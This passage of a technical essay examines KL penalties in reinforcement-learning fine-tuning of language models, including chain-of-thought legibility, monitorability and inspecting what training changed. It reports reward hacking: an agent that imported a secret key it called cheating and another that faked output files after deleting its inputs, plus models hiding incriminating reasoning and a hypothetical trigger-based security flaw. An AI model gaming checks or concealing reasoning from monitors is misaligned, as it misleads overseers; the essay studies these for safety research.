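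The reference model also needs good evidence about how trusted people behave in the situations the agent will meet. In an unfamiliar situation, its probabilities are largely guesses, so a penalty measured against them gives the agent room to do things those people would never do. Until someone can build the cautious imitator, developers can approximate its most useful behavior by having the agent stop and ask a person when several separately trained models make different predictions about what a demonstrator would do next.

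## Does staying close make the changes easier to inspect?

Developers cannot predict everything that fine-tuning will change in a model, so someone has to look for the changes afterwards. The hope is that there will be less to find if the policy stays close to its base model. This hope combines three claims. First, if the base model reasons in ordinary language, a policy close to it should too, so people can read its reasoning. Second, comparing the two models should show where training changed the policy. Third, tools built to study the base model's internals should still work on the policy.

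### Readable reasoning

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and developers often have another model read it for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes this monitoring as potentially far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone, but fragile, because changes in training could spoil it. For monitoring to work, the reasoning has to be legible, meaning that a reader can follow it, and complete, meaning that it contains every step. The scoring guide in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) rates the two separately. Confused reasoning can still be legible, and reasoning in a language the reader doesn't know can still be complete.

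A verifiable reward usually checks only the final answer, so it puts no direct pressure on the wording of the reasoning. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, study what follows from this. They define a policy's language drift as the average, over prompts, of

KL(human language‖policy)

where "human language" is the unknown distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write.

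Sullivan and Koller prove that training on answers alone permits unlimited drift. Their example is a policy that always writes the reasoning a person would be least likely to write, followed by the answer most likely to be correct. Mixing more and more of this policy into the base model never lowers the reward, but the drift grows without limit. Drift under supervised fine-tuning has a finite limit, because the policy can't end up further from the training examples than it started, and those examples are a fixed distance from human language. That limit may be enormous, though, and Sullivan and Koller accept that a particular supervised run could drift further than a particular reinforcement learning run.

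Neither proof includes a KL penalty, and adding one restores a finite limit on drift at the optimum. With rewards of 0 and 1, the optimal policy (the tilted distribution) lowers any response's probability by at most a factor of exp(1/β) relative to the reference model, so its drift exceeds the reference model's by at most 1/β nats. This bound is 10 nats at β = 0.1, but at β = 0.001 it is 1,000 nats, which is too loose to constrain much.

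The ordinary penalty, reverse KL, also penalises added behaviour, which this definition of drift gives little weight to because forward KL mainly penalises abandoned behaviour. A policy that writes gibberish half the time and human text the other half has a drift of only 0.69 nats. If the base model writes such gibberish once in a million responses, the same policy has a reverse KL of 6.2 nats.

### What readability costs

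Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a policy can reach. The policy with the highest reward gives the most likely answer every time. People sometimes give other answers, so the KL divergence from human language to that policy is infinite, and every finite limit rules it out. Sullivan and Koller conclude that frontier developers can't make reasoning easier to monitor without harming performance.

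The harm could be very small. Sullivan and Koller concede that they don't know how quickly the attainable reward rises as the limit loosens, that the drift in this theorem can lie entirely in the answers, and that they have no experiment to test it. Suppose people solve half of a set of problems. A policy that copies their correct solutions 99% of the time and their wrong ones 1% of the time has a drift of 1.6 nats, and at 99.99% the drift is 3.9 nats. Everything this policy writes is something a person might have written, so here a limit of 4 nats would reduce accuracy by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

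Problems that people can't solve are a harder case. Human-like reasoning about them mostly leads to wrong answers, so Sullivan and Koller argue that a policy that kept this reasoning and still answered correctly would have to be using the words with new meanings. Unreadable shorthand that leads to right answers should spread the way cheating does on a pass/fail test, because the optimal policy keeps the base model's ratio of shorthand to ordinary reasoning among correct answers. Shorthand therefore becomes common only where ordinary reasoning almost never leads to a correct answer.

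Sullivan and Koller likewise expect drift mainly on tasks that are new to the model. They trained three small pretrained models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, with either supervised fine-tuning on annotated solutions or reinforcement learning on final answers, using five random seeds each. To measure legibility, they cut off each piece of reasoning at ten points and asked three other small chat models, which hadn't seen the problem, to guess the answer it was leading to. The last two columns give the area between the two methods' legibility curves. Negative values mean reinforcement learning made the reasoning harder to follow than supervised fine-tuning did.

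| Model | Correct before training (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) | After supervised training (%) | Legibility gap, best versions | Legibility gap, versions of similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1B | 8 | 23 | 32 | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Gemma, 1B | 3 | 12 | 24 | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Qwen, 1.5B | 61 | 79 | 63 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Qwen could already solve most of the problems before reinforcement learning. About two-thirds of its gain in reward came from learning to stop after answering instead of inventing another question, and its reasoning stayed as legible as the supervised version's. Llama and Gemma had more to learn, and their reasoning became harder to follow. Separately trained copies of each of these two models were also worse at following each other's reasoning after reinforcement learning than after supervised training, so another copy trained on the same data may be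 a poor monitor.

The pattern fits the hypothesis, but it rests on three models and one dataset. The test can't separate strange language from mistakes. For example, one Llama model confused the price of a dog with the price of its grooming, and a reader could understand that sentence and still guess the wrong answer. Sullivan and Koller didn't vary a KL penalty, so their runs show where drift appears but not whether staying close would have prevented it.

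### Illegible reasoning in deployed models

Larger models have produced much stranger text. When the evaluator METR examined OpenAI's GPT-5, it found reasoning that included "But forging above" and "Ear illusions" between ordinary remarks about writing code. A commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours* quotes "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" from OpenAI's o3. The commenter doubts that the repetition made o3's reasoning more efficient and thinks the model's style drifted because training didn't reward it for writing like a person.

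The evidence from open models is weaker than it first appeared. Jose (2025) reported that several reasoning models, including DeepSeek's R1, wrote partly illegible reasoning, and that removing the illegible parts harmed their performance. In *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated the R1 experiment on 100 difficult science questions, with a different company running the model.

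| Company running R1 | Mean illegibility score | Scores of 7 or more (%) | Correct answers (%) | Incorrect answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targon (original) | 4.3 | 20.3 | 36.6 | 40.3 |
| Novita (repeat) | 2.3 | 0 | 40.5 | 28.8 |

Much of the gibberish therefore seems to have come from a faulty installation, not from R1's training. Jose found this convincing and agreed that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims, but maintained that a model might still get some use out of text that people can't read. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* also describes difficulty reproducing the behaviour in open models and the limits of using an AI judge to detect it. Before blaming drift, a developer should check that the model is running correctly.

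Odd wording doesn't necessarily defeat a monitor. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) says that when a model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to notice that use. Weaker monitors may struggle, however. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) examined 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 models and found that reasoning from the best-performing models helped weaker readers least.

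### Readable but incomplete

A penalty for moving away from the base model can keep a model's written reasoning in ordinary language, but that reasoning may still leave out steps. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that base models that predict text better can do more reasoning without writing it down. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of this relationship. If a base model can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning, a fine-tuned model that stays close to it can too.

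The contribution of reinforcement learning is less clear. An earlier OpenAI paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce the monitorability of o3 or GPT-5.1 Codex Max. The newer work finds that such training can increase a model's control over what it writes in its reasoning, which could help it leave out incriminating steps. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' did. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of frontier models at the UK AI Security Institute, which likewise found that many of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than expected.

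A penalty on the reasoning might even make it less truthful. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) advises developers, other things being equal, not to train reasoning to "look nice". A KL penalty is a mild form of such training, because it favours reasoning that resembles the reference model's, regardless of what the policy is about to do. Golechha, Black and Bloom's penalised model wrote quite readable reasoning about solving problems honestly, then submitted a hack.

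Developers can also train for informative reasoning directly. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a further training stage that rewards reasoning for its mutual information with the model's output, a measure of how much the reasoning reveals about what the model will produce. The method needs no labels or monitor. It improved monitoring in three models whose reasoning had become less informative after training to shorten it, training to evade a monitor, or training on synthetic documents. This addresses the completeness of the reasoning, which staying close to a base model does not affect.

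### Finding what training changed

Training software that applies a KL penalty already computes ln(π/ρ) for each token, so an inspector can save these log-ratios as well as their average. A total of 5 nats over a 1,000-token response might come from 0.005 nats on every token, which suggests a slight change of style throughout, or from a single token that became 148 times as likely. In the second case, the saved log-ratios identify the token to examine.

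Log-ratios for whole responses also give some indication of what training rewarded. At the optimum, β · ln(π/ρ) equals the reward minus a constant. In the running example at β = 1, the log-ratios for A, B and C are −0.53, 0.48 and 2.48. Someone with both models could work out, without seeing the reward, that B earned 1 point more than A, and C 2 points more than B. Real policies rarely reach the optimum, so the ratios record what training did but are only a rough guide to what it rewarded. With an agent, they show the step where the policy departed from the reference model, but not the ordinary-looking steps that follow from it.

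*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) cites a method by Aranguri and McGrath that exaggerates the difference between two models to reveal rare behaviour. A simplified version multiplies each response's probability under the policy, π, by (π/ρ)ᵏ, where ρ is its probability under the base model, and rescales the results to sum to 1. If training raised a fault's frequency from 1 in a million responses to 1 in 10,000 and changed little else, the fault appears in about 1% of the exaggerated model's responses at k = 1 and in about half at k = 2.

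Minder and colleagues compared activations, the numbers that pass between a network's layers, instead of output probabilities. They ran 10,000 samples of ordinary web text through a model and its fine-tuned version, then averaged the difference in a middle layer's activations across samples for each of the first five tokens. They translated this difference into words the model associates with it, and also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations to exaggerate whatever it represents. Fine-tuning on number sequences had given one model a preference for cats. When they added the difference and asked this model for a joke about a barista and a physicist, its answer turned to cats and coffee.

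They tested the method on 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts, such as bad advice on baking cakes, and others had learned to give harmful advice, express love for cats or play a word-guessing game. An AI agent based on GPT-5 could prompt both the original and the fine-tuned model, and tried to work out what each model had been fine-tuned to do. A grader with access to the answer then scored the agent's description from 1 to 5.

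| Evidence available to the agent | Broad purpose found (% of models) | Scored at least 4 (% of models) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary responses and 50 further prompts | 39 | 1 |
| Activation differences and no further prompts | 82 | 24 |
| Activation differences and 5 further prompts | 91 | 30 |

An inspector with access to both models can therefore recover a lot, but closeness doesn't seem to be the reason. For five of the false facts, Minder and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with the purely pretrained model instead of the chat model it came from. The difference then also included all the chat training, yet the agent did about as well as before.

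The traces seem to be readable because the training was narrow. When every example is about cake, a network can improve its predictions by representing cake even on unrelated text. Minder and colleagues checked this by replacing the relevant part of the fine-tuned model's activations with the original model's. This worsened predictions of the fine-tuning text and, for two of three models, improved predictions of ordinary web text.

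Mixing pretraining text into the fine-tuning data is itself an anchor, and it mostly removed the traces. One web sample for every ten fine-tuning samples weakened them substantially. With equal amounts of each, the agent's average score no longer rose above 2 in any setting, although the models still learned the false facts, some of them less well. An anchor that protects old abilities can therefore make a new belief harder to find. Minder and colleagues also found few or no traces after broad, chat-style fine-tuning, so the method's success on narrow training is little evidence of how easily an inspector could read the changes in a typical commercial model.

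### Do tools for the base model still work?

Researchers often study activations with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents them as combinations of a few features from a very large set. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a tone. Training an autoencoder and interpreting its features take a lot of work, so it would help if one trained on the base model still worked on the fine-tuned model.

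Researchers test an autoencoder by replacing a model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions and measuring how much worse the model's predictions become. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, includes this test on conversations written by a 9-billion-parameter chat model. Autoencoders trained on the base model did almost as well as those trained on the chat model. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), a base-model autoencoder raised the prediction loss by 0.863 on the 2-billion-parameter base model and by 0.886 on its chat version, but this test used web text, where chat training may make little difference.

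*Gemma Scope* suggests that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly a model uses its old features, and that the new features it adds have little effect on next-token prediction. Those new features could still matter a lot to an inspector. A tool built for the base model can work well on average after fine-tuning but miss part of the behaviour that fine-tuning was meant to instil. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared base-model autoencoders with versions further trained on chats. Their prediction losses were similar, but the base version was worse at reconstructing the direction in activation space that governs refusal of harmful requests. Its reconstruction had a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the true direction, so it missed 26% of the direction's squared length. The chat version's similarity was 0.98, so it missed 4%.

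A tool trained on the base model can still find a serious change in a later version if the change uses features the base model already had. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the GPT-4o base model, applied it to later versions, and found features that control whether a model becomes broadly misaligned. Researchers have also developed crosscoders, which are autoencoders trained on two models at once, to find features that exist in only one of them. None of these studies compared policies at different divergences from the same base model, so they don't show whether a stronger divergence penalty would make the tools transfer better.

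### Changes that an average hides

A model can change in important ways while its average divergence from the base model stays small. Suppose a policy inserts a security flaw whenever a prompt mentions a certain company, as one prompt in a million does, and the base model would insert that flaw once in a billion responses. On a prompt that mentions the company, the divergence is 20.7 nats. Averaged over all prompts, it is about 0.00002 nats, far below the noise in any estimate. An inspector would need to sample about 3 million ordinary prompts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one that mentions the company.

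Conversely, a policy might end every reply with a fixed disclaimer that the base model would write once in a billion responses. Its average divergence is a million times larger, yet anyone who reads a single reply will see the change. Divergence is therefore a poor measure of how hard a change is to notice.

Looking at the largest log-ratios instead of the average helps only if the test prompts include the trigger. Comparing activations may avoid this problem, since Minder and colleagues found traces of fine-tuning in activations on web text unrelated to the training. But a developer who hid the flaw among broad training data, or mixed in enough pretraining text, would probably weaken those traces.

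### When inspection benefits from closeness

The strongest case for staying close as an aid to inspection is that it can keep the model's reasoning readable. For this to work, the reference model must itself reason in ordinary language, which a model that has already been through heavy reinforcement learning may not do. The penalty must cover the reasoning as well as the answer, and β must be large enough to have an effect. Readable reasoning must also solve the task often enough for training to reinforce it, so developers should expect the most drift on problems the base model almost never solves. Even when these conditions hold, developers need to test separately whether the reasoning is complete, for example by checking whether a monitor can predict the model's actions from it.

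Access to the reference model matters more for locating changes than closeness to it. Developers should keep a copy of the model from before each stage of training and give inspectors both versions, since a narrow change can stay visible even when the total difference is large. They should measure divergence on prompts that include likely triggers, and report the largest values as well as the average. Before relying on an old autoencoder, they should check that it reconstructs the behaviour they care about, and train it further or use a crosscoder if it doesn't.

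## Why do many recent training recipes omit the penalty?

By late 2026, many developers of reasoning models and agents no longer penalised divergence from the base model. Lambert describes current practice as a small fixed β or, in many recipes with verifiable rewards, no KL term. Developers mostly dropped the penalty to speed up training or save memory, and the comparisons behind that choice measured little besides reward. The success of strong models trained without the penalty therefore doesn't show that the reasons for using it are mistaken.

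### Recipes with and without the penalty

GLM-5, an open-weight Chinese model, was trained to reason with right-or-wrong rewards on mathematics, science, programming and problems that require tools. Its developers started from an algorithm with a KL penalty and removed the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement" (*GLM-5*, 2026). They give no figures for the gain.

Accounts differ on whether Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 was trained with a penalty. Lambert says that the recipes from K2 to Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (*Kimi K3*, 2026), had no KL penalty and no reference policy. Other accounts say K2 had a penalty, because its objective contains a regularising term. Nain (2025), in *Kimi K2*, explains that K2 reuses the method of an earlier model, Kimi 1.5, and learns from responses sampled from the previous policy. The regularising term measures change from that previous policy, so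 K2 had a penalty but no fixed reference model. Moonshot's report, *Kimi K2* (2025), also describes an extra loss on hand-selected data to prevent forgetting.

The Allen Institute for AI left the penalty out when training Olmo 3 (2025) to allow less restricted updates, and reported that this caused neither over-optimisation nor instability. DeepSeek's researchers varied the strength of the penalty by domain in DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025). They found that different domains benefit from different strengths, and that training on mathematics can work better with a weak penalty or none.

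Some recipes omit the penalty during reinforcement learning and then pull the policy back afterwards. GLM-5 went through several stages of training, and its developers warn that optimising for one objective after another can erode earlier skills. They therefore ended with a stage of distillation, in which earlier checkpoints of the same model act as teachers. The model being trained, the student, responds to prompts from a teacher's own training set, and the reward for each token is

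ln(π_teacher/π_student)

Averaged over the tokens the student might choose next, this reward equals −KL(student‖teacher). So the only reward in the last stage of GLM-5's training is a KL penalty, whose reference model depends on the type of prompt. *Motif 3* (2026) uses a similar stage to combine several specialist models into one. It omits both the task reward and the penalty for moving away from a separate reference model, since the specialists already supply the target.

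### Why developers removed it

*DAPO* (Yu et al., 2025), a recipe for training models to reason at length, made an influential argument for removing the penalty. Developers who train on human preferences want to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far from the base model. But a model that learns to write long chains of reasoning moves far from the base model anyway, so *DAPO* argues that the penalty is unnecessary.

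A pass/fail reward can rise by at most 1 point, so the optimal policy never diverges from the base model by more than 1/β nats in total, however long the response. At β = 0.04 that is 25 nats, or 0.0025 nats per token over a 10,000-token response. A model that adopts a new habit, such as checking each step, could easily exceed this. At β = 0.001 the limit is 0.1 nats per token, which is much less restrictive.

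However, a model that can already solve a problem doesn't need to move far. It only has to give its existing correct answers more often, which takes 2.3 nats if it starts at 10% accuracy. Rearranging the formula that Dymetman uses to choose β gives the accuracy of the optimal policy:

| Base model's accuracy | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94% | 99.96% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5% | 69% | over 99.99% |
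| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 2.2% | over 99.99% |

A fairly strong penalty barely reduces the performance a capable base model can reach, but it stops a weak one from learning. With a weak penalty, the optimum is excellent even for a model that starts out answering correctly one time in a million, but training is unlikely to find it by reinforcing correct answers that almost never appear. Such a model probably has to learn a new way of reasoning, and the penalty applies to every token of that reasoning.

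Developers also argue that the penalty is less necessary when rewards are verifiable. Lambert calls such rewards much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models. Using them avoids relying on a reward model's accuracy, but the model being trained can still cheat if the checks are poor.

The checks can be poor. In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained agents to work in a computer's command line. They had a language model generate about 14,600 tasks, each with a program to check the result. They later had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, review the tasks. It classified 76% as having checks too weak to test the result fully, 11% as leaving the answer or the tests where the agent could find them, and 8% as having no fault. Ivison and colleagues then repaired 12,440 tasks and dropped 1,036. The review relied on a model's judgement, but it suggests that a verifiable reward can still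 be easy to exploit.

A simpler reason is to save compute and memory, whether or not the penalty would help. The reference model has to process every token the policy generates, and it takes up memory while it does so. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which trained a model for science and mathematics, dropped the penalty because its two H100 processors couldn't hold both the policy and a reference model. For Kimi K3, a second copy at 16 bits per parameter would occupy 5.6 terabytes, the full memory of seventy 80-gigabyte processors. Developers who train only a small add-on to the weights need much less extra memory, because switching off the add-on restores the base model.

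### What happens when researchers switch it on

Ivison and colleagues tried a small KL penalty because their runs were unstable and often collapsed after about 300 steps. The penalty made the collapse less severe but lowered overall reward. They give no figures for this comparison. Their final recipe omits the penalty (β = 0), and a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with that recipe improved from 41.9% to 57.2% on Terminal-Bench Lite, a test of command-line tasks.

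Experiments with exact answer checks suggest that how much harm the penalty does depends on its strength and the model's ability. In Kaczér and colleagues' test on school mathematics, only a strong penalty did much harm. In Ackermann and colleagues' runs, the penalty held back the weaker model but hardly affected the stronger one.

What these ablations test also depends on how the software computes the penalty. GRPO, the algorithm behind many of these recipes, estimates the divergence at each token with

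k₃ = ρ/π − 1 − ln(ρ/π)

where π and ρ are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to the sampled token. Averaged over the policy's samples, k₃ equals the reverse KL. But training uses the gradient of the estimate, and *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) proves that the gradient GRPO computes from k₃ is a biased estimate of the gradient of the reverse KL.

The bias has a simple form when the policy makes a single choice. Differentiating k₃ gives (1 − ρ/π) times the gradient of ln π. Averaging this over the policy's samples gives the gradient of forward KL, KL(reference‖policy). GRPO's penalty therefore estimates reverse KL, KL(policy‖reference), but its average gradient is that of forward KL.

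The difference matters most for rare behaviour. The factor 1 − ρ/π can never exceed 1, however unlikely the response was under the reference model. Suppose training has increased the frequency of a cheat from one in a million responses to half of them. Reverse KL would weight its gradient by ln(π/ρ), or 13.1, whereas k₃ would weight it by almost exactly 1. But for a response that the policy now almost never produces, k₃ pushes the probability back up much more strongly than reverse KL does.

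An ablation that switches this version of the penalty on and off gives little evidence about whether reverse KL would discourage a rare cheat. DeepSeek's researchers corrected the estimator in DeepSeek-V3.2 by reweighting it with the ratio between the current policy and the one that generated the samples. Comparing recipes by their value of β requires knowing which estimator each one uses and whether it enters the reward or the loss.

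### Limits on drift from the sampler

Recent recipes for agents still limit divergence, but they measure it from the copy of the policy that generates the responses rather than from the base model. Training relies on an accurate probability for each sampled token. That probability is wrong when the training and inference engines compute different values, or when the policy has been updated since a long response began.

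Small errors add up over long responses. Suppose the two engines' log-probabilities differ at random by about 0.01 per token. Over 100 tokens, the typical error in the log-probability of the whole response is 0.1. Over 50,000 tokens it is 2.2, enough to make a response look nine times more or less probable than it was. Ivison and colleagues saw instability increase after 10 turns of interaction, but none in early runs with fewer than 5 turns.

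They controlled it partly with Qi and colleagues' Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO). PPO limits the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities, which is a poor guide to how far the whole distribution has moved. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.0003, the ratio is 3, far outside PPO's usual range of 0.8 to 1.2, although hardly any probability has moved. If another token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio of 0.81 is within the range, although 19% of the total probability has moved to other tokens.

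DPPO treats each position as a choice between the sampled token and all other tokens, and measures the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. For the two tokens, the changes are 0.0002 and 0.19. Ivison and colleagues set the threshold at 0.1, so only the second token exceeds it. Training ignores tokens that DPPO masks for exceeding the threshold. In their runs, DPPO limited the collapse they saw with GRPO.

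GLM-5 uses a related filter called IcePop. It computes each sampled token's probability in both the training and inference engines, using the same weights, and drops the token from the update if one probability is more than twice the other. Motif 3's distillation stage uses the same filter with its own range of allowed ratios.

Other remedies for the same problem have even less to do with a base model. Ivison and colleagues computed the last layer of the network in 32-bit precision, which greatly reduced the largest disagreements between the engines. They also sampled 32 responses per task instead of 8. GLM-5's attention mechanism selects the 2,048 most relevant earlier positions for each new token. Performance collapsed within a few steps when the selection routine could give different results on identical inputs. Switching to a slightly slower routine that always gives the same result fixed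 this.

Matching the numerical precision of the training and inference engines may not be enough to make them agree. Applied Compute, a company that trains agents, measured the KL divergence between the two engines for Kimi K3. It was about the same when both used 16-bit numbers as when the inference engine stored much of the model in 4-bit numbers.

*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) separates this problem from the question of staying close to a base model. Several of its experiments train models from scratch, so they have no base model. The GRPO comparison runs instead use a penalty, with β = 0.04, for moving away from the copy of the model that generated the samples. Without this penalty, GRPO collapsed on tasks that gave a reward only at the end, and its errors increased during training. The penalty kept the policy near its training data during several passes over that data.

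A limit of this kind doesn't directly address any of the five reasons, because the sampler changes with the policy. After a thousand updates, the sampler has forgotten the same things as the policy and cheats just as often. Its reasoning is just as hard to read, its responses may be just as unfamiliar to a reward model, and it gives no more weight to the base model's preferences.

Even without a penalty, PPO's limit on each update tends to keep the policy near its starting point, as Gao and colleagues noted, and so does on-policy training itself. Lambert shows a run of about a million episodes on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with β = 0, in which the KL from the reference rose and then fluctuated while the reward kept climbing. A recipe without a penalty can therefore produce a policy that is fairly close to its base model, so its success doesn't show that closeness is unimportant.

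### What the comparisons left untested

The Tmax comparison is good evidence that a small penalty can lower reward on command-line tasks, but weaker evidence that the penalty made the agents worse. Ivison and colleagues compared the runs by training reward before they repaired the tasks, when most of the checks may have been too weak. The model trained without a penalty could have earned some of its extra reward by passing checks without doing the work. Nobody has shown that it did, but scoring both models with stricter checks would settle the question.

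Ivison and colleagues' final model does sometimes cheat. In a light review of its attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.0, they found two clear cases. In one, the agent was asked to break a cipher but imported the secret key from the program, described this in its reasoning as cheating and submitted it anyway. In the other, it accidentally deleted the documents it was meant to process, created placeholder files with the same names and wrote the expected results by hand. Both attempts scored zero. Without a similar review of a model trained with the penalty, we can't tell whether the penalty would have made cheating rarer.

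The evidence on forgetting is encouraging but narrow. After training without a penalty, the same model improved from 44.0% to 53.5% on SWE-Bench Verified, which tests bug fixing, and from 73.3% to 91.1% on competition mathematics. These gains rule out a general collapse of its abilities. They don't cover translation, factual knowledge or the refusal of dangerous requests, which Ivison and colleagues had no reason to test for a command-line agent. Dymetman warns that an objective with β = 0 makes no reference to the base model, so forgetting can occur. The final stage of GLM-5's training suggests that its developers took this risk seriously.

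These comparisons also can't show whether the penalty keeps a reward model accurate, because they use exact checks, which involve no reward model. GLM-5's developers describe removing the penalty for the reasoning stage, but a later stage trains the model to be empathetic and to write well, partly with learned reward models, which they consider more open to exploitation. That stage combines rules, two kinds of learned judge and examples written by people. Their reason for dropping the penalty in mathematics doesn't establish whether to use one there.

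Average reward also doesn't measure the loss of variety that concerned Korbak and colleagues, or whether people can still follow the model's reasoning or find what training changed. Ivison and colleagues published the responses and log-probabilities from their training run, so other researchers could examine some of these effects without repeating the run.

A fairer test of the five reasons would train policies with and without the penalty to the same true accuracy, using a correctly computed reverse KL and the same control on sampler drift. It would then compare the variety of their outputs, their performance on unrelated tasks, how often they cheat under stricter checks, and how readable their reasoning is. If the unpenalised policy did as well on all of these, developers would have a reason beyond speed and memory to omit the penalty, at least for tasks with checkable answers.

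## Which reference, data, direction and schedule does each reason call for?

Developers who turn on a KL penalty usually use their software's defaults. The reference is the model at the start of reinforcement learning, the prompts are the training prompts, the software compares probabilities token by token, and β stays constant. These defaults are close to what the Bayesian reason requires. The other four reasons call for different designs, so a developer who accepts several reasons may need several anchors.

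### One anchor for each reason

If the base model is a prior, the reference should be the model whose probabilities contain information that the reward lacks. It has to stay fixed, because replacing it with the updated policy counts the same reward twice. Maximizing reward with a reverse KL penalty over whole responses has the tilted distribution as its optimum. β can start high and decrease, as in Dymetman's toy model, but its final value defines the posterior.

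A developer can also write down the target distribution and train towards it, as Kruszewski and colleagues do. The choice of KL direction then affects how the model fits the target, rather than how its distance from the base model is measured. Forward KL preserves more variety but loses some precision.

Training prompts rarely exercise every ability worth keeping, so a penalty meant to preserve old abilities needs prompts from the old tasks. The reference should be the last model that could still do those tasks. Forward KL suits this purpose because it mainly penalises the fine-tuned model for dropping behaviour that the reference still has. If the developer later switches to a reference that has already forgotten an ability, the penalty no longer helps preserve it.

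If the goal is to keep the reward model accurate, the reference should be the models that wrote the compared responses, and it can be updated whenever labelers compare new ones. If the goal is to prevent reward hacking, the reference should be a model that rarely cheats, and the policy has to stay anchored to it for the whole run. Loosening the anchor late in training is risky because the policy may have become better at finding flaws in the reward. If the goal is to make the model easier to inspect, the best reference is the model that inspectors have studied most.

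| Reason | Reference model | Prompts | What to compare | Direction | May the anchor loosen or move? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | Model whose odds add to the reward | Training prompts | Whole responses | Reverse | β may fall to a chosen value; reference stays fixed |
| Old abilities | Last model that had each ability | Old tasks' prompts | Token probabilities on good responses; test scores | Forward | May loosen while test scores hold; reference stays fixed |
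| Reward accuracy | Models that wrote the compared responses | Labelled prompts and similar ones | Whole responses | Reverse, preferably chi-squared | Moves after relabelling |
| Reward hacking | Model that rarely cheats | All rewarded prompts, especially hard ones | Whole runs and the states they reach | Reverse, or a cap on π/ρ | Should not loosen; moves only to a policy checked for cheating |
| Inspection | Model that inspectors know best | Broad prompts, including likely triggers | Written reasoning and activations | Both, with the largest values | Moves once inspectors have studied the new model |

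### A case with three possible references

Suppose a developer pretrains a model, instruction-tunes it and runs a first round of reinforcement learning. Labelers compare responses from the resulting checkpoint, and the developer trains a new reward model on their choices. The developer then restarts from the instruction-tuned model and trains it against the new reward model, because Wolf and colleagues found restarting more reliable than continuing.

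The rewards for A, B and C are again 0, 1 and 3. The last two columns below describe the optimal policy at β = 1 for each reference. We compute the amplification factor for the reward model's error by comparing the policy with the later checkpoint.

| Reference model | A | B | C | C in the optimal policy | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 70% | 29% | 1% | 12% | 1.97 |
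| Instruction-tuned | 30% | 65% | 5% | 33% | 1.03 |
| Later checkpoint | 5% | 55% | 40% | 84% | 1.34 |

With the same reward and β, changing the reference changes how often the policy gives C from 12% to 84%. With the instruction-tuned reference, the penalty starts at zero but the amplification factor starts at 1.60, because the new reward model was trained on the checkpoint's responses. As the policy moves towards the checkpoint, the reward becomes more accurate and the penalty rises, reaching 0.65 nats at the checkpoint. The optimal policy is close to the checkpoint at β = 1, but well past it at β = 0.25, where the factor is back up to 1.57.

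The other reasons also favor different reference models. Translation skills lost during instruction tuning survive only in the pretrained model, whereas the habit of refusing dangerous requests may exist only in the instruction-tuned model and the checkpoint. The checkpoint may also have learned to cheat during the first round. If it cheats in 10% of responses, a policy can cheat half the time and be only 0.5 nats from the checkpoint. If the instruction-tuned model cheats once in 10,000 responses, the same policy is 3.9 nats from that model. Inspectors might have autoencoders for the pretrained model but know the reasoning style of the instruction-tuned one.

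Splitting the penalty equally between two references is an imperfect compromise. The optimal policy is then the geometric mean of the two models, reweighted by reward, and that mean is low wherever either model gives a low probability. If the models use a cheat at rates of 10% and 1 in 10,000, its rate is about 0.3% before reward is applied. This helps against cheating, but it also makes an ability that only one of the models has less likely to appear. Giving each purpose its own term is better, for example a reverse penalty on rewarded prompts and a forward penalty on translation prompts.

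Some evidence suggests that an outdated reference does harm. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model until its score on competition problems peaked, then continued from the best checkpoint with a penalty that used that checkpoint as the reference. When they used the original base model as the reference instead, performance deteriorated rapidly, though they give no figures. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reaches the related theoretical conclusion that a penalty preserves useful variety when the base model is already capable but can hold back learning when the base model is weak.

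### Which penalty does the software apply?

GRPO's estimator k₃, which in practice penalises forward KL, is one of three common formulas for estimating reverse KL from the policy's samples:

k₁ = ln(π/ρ)

k₂ = ½ · [ln(π/ρ)]²

k₃ = ρ/π − 1 − ln(ρ/π)

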